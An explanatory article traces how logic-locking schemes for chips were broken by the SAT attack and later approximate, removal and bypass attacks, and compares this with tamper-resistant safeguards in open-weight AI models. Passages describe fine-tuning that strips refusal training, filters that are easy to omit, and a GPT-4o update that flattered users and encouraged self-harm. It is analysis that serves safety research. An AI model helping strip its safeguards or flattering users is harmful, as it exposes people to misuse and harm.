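# What the breaking of logic locking predicts for tamper-resistant safeguards in open-weight AI models

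## Locked chips and open model weights

Logic locking is meant to protect the design of a computer chip from the factory that makes it. The designer adds extra inputs to the circuit, and the chip computes correctly only when those inputs carry a secret string of bits, the key. The first scheme dates from 2008. Since 2015 researchers have broken one scheme after another, including several that their inventors had called provably secure.

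Artificial intelligence has a similar problem. Some developers publish all the trained parameters of their models, so anyone can download, run and retrain them. Researchers are trying to build safeguards into these models that would still work after someone has tried to remove them by retraining.

### Why designers lock their chips

A chip factory is expensive to build and keep up to date, and most chip companies no longer own one. They design the circuit and pay a firm such as TSMC or Samsung to produce it in a foundry, a factory that makes chips for other companies. *Keynote*, a survey of logic locking (Chakraborty, Jayasankaran and colleagues, 2019), puts the number of such "fabless" companies, which include Qualcomm and Broadcom, at about 1,350.

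A foundry cannot work from a partial drawing. The designer has to send layout files that describe the whole chip, and from those files the foundry can extract the netlist, which is the full list of the circuit's gates and the wires between them. (A gate is a small component that computes one simple logical function, such as the AND of two bits.)

Designers fear three losses from this arrangement. Someone with the files can copy the design, or a valuable block of it, and sell it as their own. The foundry can overproduce, making more chips than the customer ordered and selling the surplus. A competitor can reverse-engineer the design, working out from the layout how the circuit works, and so learn a proprietary algorithm without paying for it. Chakraborty and colleagues describe how the buyer of a finished chip can also do this without the foundry's help, by opening the package, stripping the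 layers, photographing each one and rebuilding the netlist from the pictures. Some companies sell this as a service.

Other defences cover only part of the supply chain. Camouflaging fills a chip with structures that look alike under a microscope, which hinders a buyer who photographs the chip but not the foundry, which has to know what it is building. Splitting production between two foundries hinders the foundries but leaves the finished chip open to study by the buyer. Chakraborty and colleagues say logic locking protects against every party: the firm that assembles the design from parts, the foundry, the test facility and the end user. That breadth largely explains why the technique attracted so much research, as well as money from the US defence research agency DARPA.

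### EPIC and the single added gate

Roy, Koushanfar and Markov published the first logic locking scheme as *EPIC* (2008), short for "ending piracy of integrated circuits". Its basic step is to cut a wire and put an XOR gate in the gap. The gate outputs 1 when its two input bits differ. One input is the signal from the cut wire and the other is a key bit, so a key bit of 0 lets the signal through unchanged and a key bit of 1 flips it.

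Suppose a circuit with three inputs computes y = (a AND b) OR c. Adding an XOR gate with key bit k to the wire that leaves the AND gate changes the circuit to y = ((a AND b) XOR k) OR c. With k = 0 it works as before. With k = 1 it gives the wrong answer on all four inputs where c is 0, but the right answer on the four where c is 1, because the OR gate then outputs 1 regardless of k. The wrong-key error rate, the share of inputs on which a locked circuit gives a wrong output under a wrong key, is therefore one half, so even in this simple example the wrong key only partly disables the chip.

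Anyone who reads the toy lock's netlist can see the XOR gate and tell that the right key bit is 0. EPIC addresses this by mixing in XNOR gates, which pass the signal when the key bit is 1, and shuffling inverters around them. Design software then reworks the circuit, which is meant to stop the gate type from revealing the key bit. Karn, Mankali and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Logic Encryption*, note that the software makes these changes in predictable ways, which later attacks exploited.

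A real lock has many such gates. With 128 key bits there are more than 10^38 possible keys, so nobody can try them all. The foundry makes the chips without knowing the key, and the designer later loads it into on-chip memory that resists physical inspection.

Every chip made from the same design needs the same locking key, so a single leak would unlock all of them. EPIC addresses this with public-key cryptography. Each chip generates its own key pair when it first powers up. The foundry sends the public key to the designer, who encrypts the shared locking key with it, signs the result and sends it back. Only that chip can decrypt the message, so the designer controls how many chips work. An error in the original protocol let an attacker recover the locking key anyway, and the inventors corrected the error in a 2010 journal version.

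*Towards a Formal Treatment of Logic Locking* (Beerel, Georgiou and colleagues, 2022) defines a locking scheme as a randomised procedure that takes a circuit C and returns a locked circuit L and a key K, such that L(K, X) = C(X) for every input X. This condition covers only the correct key. A separate definition of security has to specify how badly the chip must behave under a wrong key and how much an attacker may learn from L. Beerel and colleagues found that the field had never agreed on such a definition.

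Logic locking had a customary threat model, set out by Chakraborty and colleagues, which states what an attacker is assumed to have, be able to do and want. The attacker has the locked netlist, taken from the layout files or a dismantled chip. The attacker also has an oracle, which is a working, unlocked chip bought on the open market that accepts any input and returns the correct output. By assumption, the attacker cannot probe the chip to read the key from memory. The oracle makes a large difference because the netlist shows how the outputs depend on the key, and the oracle supplies the correct outputs for comparison. The SAT attack of 2015 uses both the netlist and the oracle to find a working key, testing the oracle with carefully chosen inputs.

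### Locking, encryption and obfuscation

The tutorial *High-Level Approaches to Hardware Security* (2022) lists logic obfuscation, logic encryption and redaction as other names for logic locking. The choice of name matters because these borrowed terms suggest guarantees that logic locking does not provide.

Encryption turns data into a form that nobody can read without the key. Its agreed standard of security is that an attacker who can obtain encryptions of any messages they choose still cannot tell which of two messages a given ciphertext hides. Beerel and colleagues hold up this standard as the model for their own field. Locking alone does not make a netlist meet such a standard. The netlist's gates and wires are visible, and only the values of the key bits are missing.

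Obfuscation in the strict sense makes a circuit or program harder to understand without changing the function it computes. It involves no key, so anyone who holds an obfuscated circuit can use it, and obfuscation alone would do nothing against a foundry that makes extra chips. Locking changes the function itself by adding inputs that must be set to the right key for the circuit to behave correctly. The tutorial describes this as adding surplus functionality, only part of which is useful. A locked netlist contains a family of circuits, one for each key, and the correct key selects the one the designer wanted.

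Karn and colleagues point out that the early schemes called "logic encryption" never encrypted any logic, and they propose one that does. It writes each gate as a bit, encrypts the bits with the standard cipher AES and turns the result back into gates. This produces a scrambled circuit, and another circuit corrects its outputs. But the designer discards the AES key, and the finished chip still depends on key bits that feed inserted gates, so strictly speaking it is a locked chip whose construction includes an encryption step.

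### Models whose weights are public

A language model's behaviour depends on its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Developers of closed models keep the weights on their own servers, and customers send in text and get text back. Anyone can download, run and change the weights of an open-weight model. Open weights alone do not make a model open source. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the account of training data that the standard definition of open source AI requires.

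The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, lists several advantages of open weights in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. Users can keep their data on their own machines, adapt the model to a particular job and rely on a version that no provider can change or withdraw. Outside researchers can also do safety work that requires the weights.

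People usually adapt a model by fine-tuning it, which means training the finished model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples. This changes the weights and can undo safeguards, the measures by which a developer tries to keep a model from helping with harm, such as a cyberattack. Tampering means changing a released model's weights or internal activity in a way that weakens or removes its safeguards. Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) note in *TAMPERBENCH* that developers may do this by accident when they fine-tune a model for a harmless product.

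Two common safeguards for closed models work poorly once the weights are released. One is the external filter, a separate program that checks the model's inputs and outputs and blocks those that look dangerous. It works because the developer runs it, but anyone who runs the model on their own machine can leave the filter out. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) call disabling such tools trivial in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*.

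The other common safeguard, refusal training, is at least built into the weights. The developer trains the model to decline harmful requests, which changes how it responds but leaves most of what it has learned in place. Casper and colleagues cite evidence that models acquire most of their core knowledge in pretraining, the long first phase of training on enormous amounts of text, and that this knowledge is hard to remove later. A tamperer therefore does not have to teach the model anything dangerous and only has to remove the refusals. AISI reports that this is often easy for someone who has the weights.

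Hossain and colleagues ran the broadest test of this point, trying nine kinds of tampering on 21 open-weight models, some of them with added defences. They gave each model a harm score from 0 to 1 for how fully and convincingly it complied with harmful requests, and counted only results in which the model lost no more than a tenth of its score on a test of general ability. Every model's harm score rose above 0.74 under at least one kind of tampering. The main comparison covers models of up to eight billion parameters, much smaller than the leading open releases of 2026, but it gives no evidence that ordinary refusal training holds up against someone determined to remove it.

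Casper and colleagues claim that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo the safeguards of any model. If they are right, safeguards can only differ in how much effort a specified kind of tampering takes to restore the blocked behaviour.

Developers also cannot recall an open-weight model after releasing it. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model. Outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI returned to the previous one. Casper and colleagues contrast this with OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which had more than three million downloads a month. If it had shown a similar fault, OpenAI could have published a better version, but people could have kept using the copies they already had.

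### How far open models trail closed ones

All this matters more because the strongest open models are only months behind closed ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured the gap on 3 December 2026 by finding when a publicly available closed model first matched each open model's score on a composite index of tests. For Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese model and the strongest open one, this was 93 days before that date. For Amazon Ergo, the strongest open model from the United States, it was 177 days before. Companies may have had equally good models in private even earlier, so the gap to the best model in existence is probably longer.

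Other estimates of the lag are similar. The research group Epoch AI found an average of four months in the first part of 2026. The lag is somewhat larger in hacking ability, where misuse is an obvious worry. Barry, writing for Epoch AI in October 2026, put it at six to seven months in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. AISI had measured four to seven months in the summer, down from six to ten through most of 2025. Published scores may make open models look closer to the frontier than they are. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on tests with secret questions.

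So a capability that closed developers now guard with filters, monitoring and account bans is likely to appear in downloadable weights within a year, and perhaps within a few months. AISI treats that interval as time for network defenders to prepare. Safeguards built into the weights could extend it only if they were much harder to remove than refusal training.

### Handing over the whole artefact

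A chip designer sends the foundry a complete layout, and an AI developer posts a complete set of weights. In both cases, the recipient can study the whole artefact in private for as long as they like and can alter their copy. The designer or developer cannot observe this or take the artefact back, but hopes that some of its capabilities will stay unusable. The similarity is limited, because a chip lock withholds correct operation from people without a key, while most model safeguards withhold a few abilities from everybody. Whether the two cases are similar enough to support a prediction needs a separate argument.

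Researchers have published logic locking schemes since 2008, and others have published attacks on them, whereas most of the work on tamper-resistant models is only a few years old. Does the record of broken locks give good reason to expect that safeguards in public weights will fail too, and if so, which kinds of safeguard?

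## How the SAT attack finds a key

Before 2015, designers judged a lock mainly by how many possible keys it had and how badly a wrong key scrambled the output. Neither measures how much work an attacker has to do. The SAT attack showed this by using a SAT solver, a program that finds values that make a logical formula true or shows that none exist.

### Key size and scrambled outputs

In the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Logic Encryption* (2014), Karri, Sinanoglu and Rajendran assume an attacker who tries random keys until the chip works. This approach seemed hopeless if the key was long enough.

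Karri and his co-authors focused on how a wrong key affects the output. A signal that a wrong key flips may never reach an output, and two flips may cancel, so they used software for simulating manufacturing faults to find the places where a flip would disturb the most output bits. They aimed for half of the bits to be wrong, because if all of them were wrong, the attacker could invert the output. With 64 of 128 bits wrong, an attacker who does not know which ones are wrong faces about 2.4 × 10^37 possibilities, more than for any other number of wrong bits.

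Pearce (2026) still gives the 50% target in a university lecture, along with the requirement that an attacker should not be able to learn the key from a manageable number of inputs and outputs. But Hu, Menon and colleagues (2019), in *Toward Efficient Evaluation of Logic Encryption Schemes*, found little agreement on how to measure a lock's security.

Designers already knew that a working chip could reveal key bits. *Logic Locking*, a tutorial by Guin and Subramanyan (2019), describes an attack that Rajendran and colleagues published in 2012. The attack treats an unknown key bit like a defect that leaves a wire stuck at one value. Standard test software finds an input that would reveal the defect, and the working chip's output on that input gives the key bit. The remedy was to place key gates so that they interfere with one another and no single input exposes one bit on its own. Even so,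 the Air Force Research Laboratory report assumed that an attacker in the foundry would have no correct pairs of inputs and outputs because the foundry receives only the locked design, although the same report describes activated chips going on sale, where the foundry could buy one.

An attacker with a working chip can feed it an input, note the output and discard every key under which the locked circuit would give a different output. A single input may rule out most of the keys, so the attacker no longer has to try them one at a time.

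The SAT attack is easier when wrong keys scramble the circuit's output heavily. Averaged over all inputs, one correct answer rules out a share of the wrong keys equal to their average error rate, because both are calculated by counting the pairs of a wrong key and an input on which that key gives a wrong output. If wrong keys give wrong outputs on half of all inputs, an average answer rules out half of those keys. If each later answer also halved the remaining wrong keys, about 128 answers would be enough to find a 128-bit key.

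The 2014 target would help the attacker even more. Under it, a wrong key should corrupt half of the output bits on any input. If a lock achieved this perfectly, a single correct answer would rule out every wrong key. The attacker would still have to work out which key was left, which a SAT solver can do.

### One round of the attack

A SAT solver works on formulas, so the attacker first translates the circuit into one. Each wire becomes a variable, and each gate becomes a few conditions. An OR gate with inputs a and b and output d gives three conditions: if a is 1 then d is 1, if b is 1 then d is 1, and if a and b are both 0 then d is 0. The formula's size grows only in proportion to the circuit's.

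The simplest attack, feeding the working chip many random inputs and asking the solver for a key that fits all the answers, fails for two reasons that Guin and Subramanyan explain. Some inputs give the same output under every key, so the attacker learns nothing from them. Two keys may also give the same outputs for every input tried so far but differ on the next one, so the attacker cannot tell when to stop.

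In *Evaluating the security of logic encryption algorithms*, Subramanyan, Ray and Malik (2015) solved both problems by having the solver choose the inputs. A round goes as follows, where L(K, X) is the output of the locked circuit with key K on input X.

1. The attacker gives the solver two copies of the locked circuit. They share one input X but have separate keys, K1 and K2. The solver looks for values that make the outputs differ, so that L(K1, X) ≠ L(K2, X), while both keys still fit all the answers collected so far. An X of this kind is a distinguishing input.
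2. The attacker feeds X to the oracle, the working chip, and records its output Y. The two keys gave different outputs on X, so at least one of them is wrong.
3. The attacker adds the condition L(K, X) = Y to the formula for both copies. This excludes K1 or K2 or both, along with every other key that gives the wrong output on X. The solver never has to list these keys.

After n rounds, the solver is looking for an X, a K1 and a K2 that satisfy

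L(K1, X) ≠ L(K2, X), and L(K1, Xi) = L(K2, Xi) = Yi for every i from 1 to n.

When the solver shows that no such values exist, the rounds end. The attacker then uses the solver to find any key that fits all the recorded answers, and that key is the result. Chip engineers routinely use the same kind of double circuit to check whether two versions of a design compute the same function.

*Robust and Attack Resilient Logic Locking with a High Application-Level Impact* (Liu, Zuzak and colleagues, 2021) states as a theorem that the attack always finds a correct key. The designer's key is never removed, because it gives the same output as the oracle on every input. Once no distinguishing input is left, the remaining keys all give the same output on every input, so they all behave like the designer's key. The attack must reach this point because each round removes at least one key and the number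 of keys is finite.

The SAT attack may find a different key from the one the designer chose. Suppose two XOR key gates sit one after the other on the same wire. Key bits 00 let the signal through unchanged, and key bits 11 flip it twice, which restores it, so the attacker can use either. *Functional Analysis Attacks on Logic Locking* (2018) groups keys that behave identically into classes and relates the attack's practicality to the number of classes in the lock.

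### A lock with two key bits

A designer can lock a circuit that computes a AND b by putting an XOR key gate on each input. The locked circuit computes (a XOR k1) AND (b XOR k2), and the correct key k1k2 is 00. There are only four possible keys and four input patterns, so the output for every combination is easy to write out.

| Input ab | Output under key 00 (correct) | Under key 01 | Under key 10 | Under key 11 | Wrong keys that the oracle's answer rules out |
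|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 11 |
| 01 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 10 |
| 10 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 01 |
| 11 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 01, 10 and 11 |

Suppose the solver picks a = 1, b = 1 as its first distinguishing input. The oracle outputs 1. Only key 00 gives that output, so the other three keys are eliminated. The solver then finds no further distinguishing input, and the attacker has the key after one query.

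This lock looks good by the older standard, since each wrong key gives a wrong output on exactly half of the inputs. The answer is so informative because an AND gate outputs 1 only when both of its inputs are 1, which fixes k1 and k2 separately.

If the solver had been less lucky and tried 00, then 01, then 10, each answer would have removed one wrong key. The attack would have taken three questions but still found the right key.

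### Six schemes and 441 circuits

Subramanyan and colleagues tested the attack on 441 circuits locked with six published schemes. They decrypted 418 (95%) and found all six schemes vulnerable. They also gave a second algorithm that can recover some key bits when the full attack does not finish, so the other 23 circuits were not necessarily safe.

A second team, El Massad, Garg and Tripunitara, reached much the same method at about the same time while working on camouflaged chips. Guessing what each camouflaged gate does is the same kind of problem as guessing key bits. Earlier work had estimated that brute force would take more than ten billion years on each of the larger test circuits, but the team recovered each one in under 42 minutes. *Logic Locking for Secure Outsourced Chip Fabrication* (2017) credits both this team and Subramanyan's with attacks on logic locking's basic premise, that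 the foundry does not know the key.

The attack needs access to the chip's internal state as well as the netlist and the oracle, though some later attacks do without the oracle. The 2015 attack works only on circuits without memory, but almost every real chip contains memory elements, so its output depends on earlier inputs as well as the current one. Most chips, however, have a scan chain, a set of test connections through which an engineer can set and read the memory elements. An attacker who can use the scan chain can treat the logic between the memory elements as a circuit without memory.

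*CycSAT* (Zhou, Jiang and Kong, 2017) states this assumption explicitly. Closing off the scan chain is an obvious countermeasure, but *Reverse Engineering Camouflaged Sequential Circuits Without Scan Access* (El Massad, Garg and Tripunitara, 2017) presents an attack on camouflaged chips that does not use the scan chain.

### Hard in the worst case

SAT was the first problem proved to be NP-complete. A formula with n variables has 2^n possible assignments. No known method is fast on every formula, and most computer scientists believe none exists. El Massad's team proved that the two problems the solver handles in their attack are, in the worst case, as hard as any in their respective complexity classes. One is to decide whether the inputs tried so far are enough, and the other is to find a choice of gates that fits the outputs observed for those inputs. This worst-case hardness does not guarantee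 that a lock is safe.

But a worst-case result shows only that some formulas are hard, and the formulas that come from ordinary circuits with a hundred or so extra gates may not be among them. *SAT Race 2015* (2016), a report on a solver competition, attributes a dramatic rise in solver performance over the preceding decades to better search heuristics and data structures. According to Guin and Subramanyan, solvers regularly handle practical formulas with millions of variables. Chip companies use solvers to verify designs, so the attackers were applying a tool that the industry had helped to make good at this sort of formula.

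The attack needs both a fast solver and a manageable number of rounds. Each round is guaranteed to eliminate only one wrong key, but Zhou and colleagues write that a single distinguishing input could exclude surprisingly many, and they call this the main reason for the attack's success.

Zhong and Guin (2022), in *Complexity Analysis of the SAT Attack on Logic Locking*, describe how each answer from the oracle gives an equation relating the key bits. In one of their examples, with three key bits, the first equation cuts the eight possible keys to four, the second to two and the third to one. The attack found a 192-bit key for the standard test circuit c880 in 76 rounds, although a key of that length has about 6 × 10^57 possible values.

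They then took nine single-output portions of standard test circuits, added key gates to each, one at a time, and ran the attack at each step. The number of rounds grew roughly in proportion to the number of key bits, whereas designers had hoped it would double with each bit. Sometimes it fell when a bit was added, as in one portion that took 138 rounds with 76 key bits and 98 with 77.

The fall depends on which answers the attacker happens to get. Zhong and Guin give the example of a small lock with four key bits and an OR gate at the output. The first answer was 1, which an OR gate can produce in three ways, and it excluded only two of the 15 wrong keys. The second answer was 0. An OR gate outputs 0 only when both inputs are 0, so this answer split the circuit into two parts that could be solved separately, and it excluded the other 13 keys. Adding a key gate can cause the solver to happen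 on such an input sooner.

More outputs also help the attacker, because each question then shows the key's effect in several places. When Zhong and Guin locked only the largest single-output portion of c880, finding a 50-bit key took 80 rounds, slightly more than the 192-bit key had taken on the full circuit, which has 32 outputs.

Their abstract's claim that the attack can break "any locking scheme" in a number of rounds proportional to key size is too strong. The evidence is a trend measured on ordinary XOR locks, and they acknowledge in the same paper that some later locks force the basic attack into exponentially many rounds. But the trend does explain why longer keys added so little security to the locks designers used before 2015.

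Solving time is also an unreliable measure of security, because it depends on the solver. *Benchmarking the Capabilities and Limitations of SAT Solvers in Defeating Obfuscation Schemes* (2018) warns that a solver that beats its rivals on many small problems may do very badly on larger ones or fail altogether. The way the attacker writes the formula can matter even more. Sweeney, Heule and Pileggi (2020) attacked Full-Lock, a lock designed to slow the solver. Some circuits locked with it had withstood 15 days of computing. They broke these circuits in seconds by using a looser translation of the circuit into a formula and adding conditions that stopped the solver from searching through equivalent possibilities. A designer who reported the 15 days as the lock's strength would have greatly overstated its security, because that figure applied to only one way of writing the formula.

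### The circuits that held out

Two test circuits were hard for the attack. One was c6288, a multiplier. Subramanyan and colleagues left it out of their 2015 analysis because multipliers are known to be hard for SAT solvers. Zhong and Guin later locked its largest portion and timed each round. The number of rounds was again modest, and nearly all the time went into the last one, in which the solver has to prove that no distinguishing input remains. With 55 key bits, the attack queried the oracle 45 times. The solver spent about 57 seconds finding the inputs for those queries and almost 19 minutes on the final proof.

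When that proof starts, every key that still fits the answers is already correct, so the multiplier mostly delays the attacker in confirming it. An attacker willing to try an unproved key would lose little by skipping the proof.

The other was c2670, which resisted for a different reason. It is a small circuit, in a test set that also included multipliers and a cipher, yet Guin and Subramanyan report that it was the most resistant in the 2015 experiments. They trace this to an AND tree, a cascade of AND gates that outputs 1 only if all of its many inputs are 1. When each of those inputs first passes through a key gate, every key makes the tree output 1 on exactly one input pattern, so the attack rules out only one key each time the oracle outputs 0. With N key bits in the tree, the attack needs about half of 2^N queries on average, or around two billion for 32 bits.

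The two-bit lock above is the smallest version of this structure. One of its four inputs determines the key at once, and the other three each rule out one wrong key. A 32-bit lock also has one input that determines the key, but it is one of 4.3 billion, and the solver cannot distinguish it from the rest.

A large AND tree resists the attack because a wrong key corrupts the output for very few inputs, which also makes the tree a poor lock. In the two-bit version, a wrong key gives wrong outputs for two of the four inputs, but in the 32-bit version it does so for only two of 4.3 billion, so a chip with the wrong key would almost always work. Liu and colleagues later proved that every locking scheme has some trade-off of this kind, with the attack needing fewer rounds the more often wrong keys give wrong outputs. Designers nevertheless took c2670 as a model, and within a year they were deliberately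 adding AND trees to their circuits.

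## Locks built to resist one attack

The AND tree in c2670 slowed the SAT attack because most answers from the oracle ruled out only one key. In 2016 two teams designed small circuits to produce this effect in any chip. Both teams showed that the attack would need about twice as many queries for each extra bit, but other attacks broke both locks within about a year.

The two teams had established attack-specific resistance, a lower bound on the work that one named method needs. A stronger kind of security holds against any method that an attacker with stated resources could use. *On the Approximation Resiliency of Logic Locking and IC Camouflaging Schemes* (Shamsi, Meade and colleagues, 2018) defines one version of this, which requires that no algorithm can, in feasible time and memory and with a high chance of success, learn the original circuit to within a negligible error. A proof about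 the SAT attack cannot establish this, because it assumes that the attacker keeps choosing distinguishing inputs until none remain, leaves the circuit unmodified and wants a key that works on every input.

### One wrong key per query

*SARLock*, by Yasin, Mazumdar and colleagues, adds a comparator that flips an output whenever the input equals the key, and a second small circuit that prevents the flip if the key is correct. Suppose the lock has three bits and the correct key is 101. A chip loaded with 110 gives a wrong output only on input 110, so the attacker can rule out 110 only by querying that input. Each of the seven wrong keys has its own input, so the attacker needs seven queries, or 2^n − 1 for a key of n bits. *Late Breaking Results*, by Hu, Cherupalli and colleagues (2024), measured exactly these counts on a standard test circuit, with 255 queries for 8 bits and 4,095 for 12.

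Anti-SAT, which Xie and Srivastava (2016) proposed in *Mitigating SAT Attack on Logic Locking*, has two blocks that compute opposite functions, g and NOT g. Both receive the same n input bits X, but each block first XORs them with its own n-bit half of the key, K1 or K2. An AND gate combines the results:

Y = g(X ⊕ K1) AND NOT g(X ⊕ K2)

Here ⊕ means XOR applied bit by bit. When Y is 1, it flips the signal on a wire in the main circuit. If K1 equals K2, at least one of the two blocks outputs 0 for every input, so Y stays at 0 and the circuit works correctly. Any of the 2^n matching pairs therefore unlocks the circuit.

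The proof counts how many wrong keys a query can rule out. Suppose g outputs 1 on p of its 2^n possible inputs. For a given X, a key makes Y equal 1 only if X ⊕ K1 is one of those p inputs and X ⊕ K2 is one of the other 2^n − p. A query therefore rules out at most p(2^n − p) wrong keys. There are 2^(2n) − 2^n wrong keys in all, so the number of queries is at least

(2^(2n) − 2^n) / (p(2^n − p)).

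If g is an AND gate, p is 1 and the bound equals 2^n, so the attacker has to try every input. With four input bits, there are 240 wrong keys and each query removes 15, so the attack takes 16 queries.

In *Anti-SAT*, a longer version of their paper, Xie and Srivastava ran the SAT attack on blocks of increasing size. The attack took 1,023 queries with 10 input bits, 4,095 with 12 and 16,383 with 14. The 14-bit run took 75 minutes, and the 16-bit run did not finish in ten hours. A block with n input bits added only about 4n gates.

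But the design that forces so many queries also means that a chip with a wrong key gives a wrong output on only one input in 2^n. The table shows the consequences for a chip that processes a billion random inputs a second.

| Input bits (n) | Queries needed, about | Wrong-key error rate | Average time between errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 256 | 1 in 256 | 0.26 microseconds |
| 16 | 65,536 | 1 in 65,536 | 66 microseconds |
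| 32 | 4.3 billion | 1 in 4.3 billion | 4.3 seconds |
| 64 | 1.8 × 10^19 | 1 in 1.8 × 10^19 | 585 years |

The SAT attack would take about 585 years at 64 bits, even at a billion queries a second. But an attacker who loads a random key gets a chip that will run for about as long before it produces a wrong output.

Choosing a different g raises the error rate but removes the bound. In one test with 16 input bits, Xie and Srivastava set p to 30,375. Wrong keys then caused a flip on about a quarter of inputs on average, and the attack finished in about three seconds, after 273 queries.

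Xie and Srivastava acknowledged that a chip with a wrong key would still work for "many" inputs, which was an understatement. They proposed adding a conventional lock of the kind that the SAT attack had already broken. The conventional lock would make wrong keys cause more errors, while the Anti-SAT block would increase the number of queries the attack needed. SARLock's designers also proposed two layers, and mixed the two keys together.

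### Two layers, solved one at a time

A layered lock produces frequent errors and takes a very large number of queries to solve, but no wrong key both causes frequent errors and is hard to exclude. A key that is wrong in the conventional layer usually gives wrong outputs on many inputs, so the oracle's answers soon exclude it. A key that is wrong only in the SARLock or Anti-SAT layer is hard to exclude, but it gives a wrong output on only one input. The attacker can therefore stop after excluding the keys that cause frequent errors, because any key that remains is wrong on few inputs, if any.

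*Appsat* (Shamsi, Li and colleagues, 2017) turned this into an attack. AppSAT runs the ordinary SAT attack, but every few rounds it takes a key that fits the answers so far and tests it on random inputs. If the key fails on some of them, the attacker adds those inputs and their correct outputs to the formula. If the measured error stays low through several checks, the attacker accepts the key.

In their 2018 paper, Shamsi and colleagues ran AppSAT on 71 circuits that combined Anti-SAT with randomly placed XOR locks. AppSAT recovered the key to the XOR locks exactly in 68 of them and never needed more than 1,200 queries. Two of the three failures were versions of c2670, where the circuit's own AND tree hid some key bits, but the recovered circuits still almost always gave the correct output.

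Shen and Zhou's *Double DIP* used a different stopping rule against SARLock. The attack accepts only inputs that rule out at least two wrong keys. Once the conventional layer is solved, each input can exclude only one SARLock key, so no acceptable input remains and the attack ends. Xu and Shakya (2017) independently developed nearly the same method. On three circuits with 32 conventional key bits, it took 442, 651 and 820 queries.

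Double DIP is easy to block. Shamsi and colleagues point out that adding one dummy key bit, which has no effect on the circuit, gives every key an equivalent key, so every input excludes at least two keys and the attack no longer stops early. Double DIP also fails against Anti-SAT, where one query can exclude 2^n − 1 wrong keys. AppSAT does not depend on how many keys a query excludes.

Both attacks drop the assumption that the attacker needs an exactly correct key, though that assumption is reasonable for some buyers. AppSAT estimates the error from a sample, so it cannot distinguish a perfect key from one that fails once in a billion inputs. With plain SARLock, a chip with a wrong key fails when the input matches that key, so anyone who knows the key in a pirated chip could make it fail on demand. *A Comparative Investigation of Approximate Attacks on Logic Encryptions* (Shen, Rezaei and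 Zhou, 2017) compared AppSAT, Double DIP and other approximate attacks and concluded that they still left a wide gap. But a competitor who wants a cheap copy of a consumer chip may never notice the errors.

### Cutting out the lock or correcting its errors

An attacker who holds the netlist can also change it. Anti-SAT made this easier because its two blocks behave unlike ordinary logic. When an AND gate with n inputs receives random bits, it outputs 1 only once in 2^n times, and the opposite block outputs 0 just as rarely. Both signals feed the lock's final gate, and few other gates receive two signals with such strong and opposite biases.

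Yasin, Mazumdar and colleagues used this to find the lock in *Security Analysis of Anti-SAT* (2016). Their attack estimates how often each wire carries a 1 and ranks the gates by how much the estimates for their two inputs differ. If several gates have similarly large differences, it selects the one that depends on all the key bits. The attacker then fixes that gate's output at the value it would have under a correct key, which disconnects the lock. The method worked on every variant of Anti-SAT and took less than two minutes on circuits of up to 22,000 gates. The four researchers, who designed SARLock, released their preprint in September 2016, the same year as Anti-SAT.

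Anti-SAT needs a very small or very large p to force many queries, but such a p also produces the biased signals that cause this weakness. SARLock has a similar problem. As Azar, Kamali and colleagues explain in *Threats on Logic Locking*, its basic form is completely separate from the original circuit, so an attacker who finds the comparator can remove it. A later scheme, SFLL, altered the original circuit as well, so that removing the lock would leave an error.

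Xu and Shakya's bypass attack leaves the lock in place and corrects the wrong outputs it causes. The attacker picks two keys at random and asks a SAT solver for the inputs on which the two versions of the circuit differ. For plain SARLock, or an Anti-SAT block wired directly to the chip's inputs, there are only two such inputs. The oracle's outputs show which input fails under which key. The attacker then keeps one of the keys and adds a small comparator that detects that key's bad input and flips the output back.

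Finding the inputs took less than two seconds for every test circuit. The correcting comparator needs roughly two gates per input bit, but many repaired circuits were smaller than the locked ones because the design software could remove much of the lock once the key was fixed.

Attackers can combine wrong keys in other ways. Shamsi and colleagues suggest building three copies of the circuit with different random keys and taking a majority vote, which works because the copies fail on different inputs. Hu and colleagues divide the inputs into groups and look for a separate key that works on each group. With 16 groups, each search on a 12-bit SARLock took 255 queries instead of 4,095. The total number of queries hardly changed, but the searches could run at the same time.

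These methods recover a working design without a correct key. Sengupta, Limaye and Sinanoglu (2021), in *Breaking CAS-Lock and Its Variants by Exploiting Structural Traces*, note that a foundry with the key can unlock surplus chips. A foundry that has only a repaired netlist has to manufacture an altered chip, but it can still steal the design. The theorem about the SAT attack does not rule this out, because it assumes that the attacker does not alter the circuit.

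### Hiding the lock

Xie and Srivastava responded to the removal attacks by disguising the Anti-SAT block. They replaced parts of it and of the surrounding circuit with look-up tables, small memories whose contents determine the function, and used key-controlled switches to mix its wires with those of the rest of the circuit. They proved that the added key bits would not reduce the number of queries the SAT attack needs below 2^n. The disguise made the lock larger and slower, and they left developing a smaller, faster version to later research.

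The new proof again covered only the SAT attack. *Removal Attacks on Logic Locking and Camouflaging Techniques* (Yasin, Mazumdar and colleagues, 2017) added an attack that first runs AppSAT. As Zhou and Zhang explain in *Generalized SAT-Attack-Resistant Logic Locking* (2021), the bits that control the disguise settle during the run. The Anti-SAT bits keep changing because the answers hardly constrain them. The attacker can then trace those bits through the netlist to the gate where they meet.

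Shen, Rezaei and Zhou, in *SAT-based Bit-flipping Attack on Logic Encryptions*, separated the conventional layer from the SARLock layer by changing one key bit at a time. Changing a bit in the conventional layer usually affects the output for many inputs, while changing a SARLock bit affects it for only a few. They then used the SAT attack on the conventional layer and the bypass attack on the SARLock layer.

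Placing the lock deeper in the circuit also had a drawback. Xu and Shakya found that when Anti-SAT took its inputs from random internal wires, some pairs of keys differed on more than 50,000 inputs, too many to correct easily. But signals inside a circuit are often correlated, so some input patterns never reach the lock. In Xie and Srivastava's tests, random placement cut the average number of queries needed for a 12-bit block from 4,095 to 1,748.

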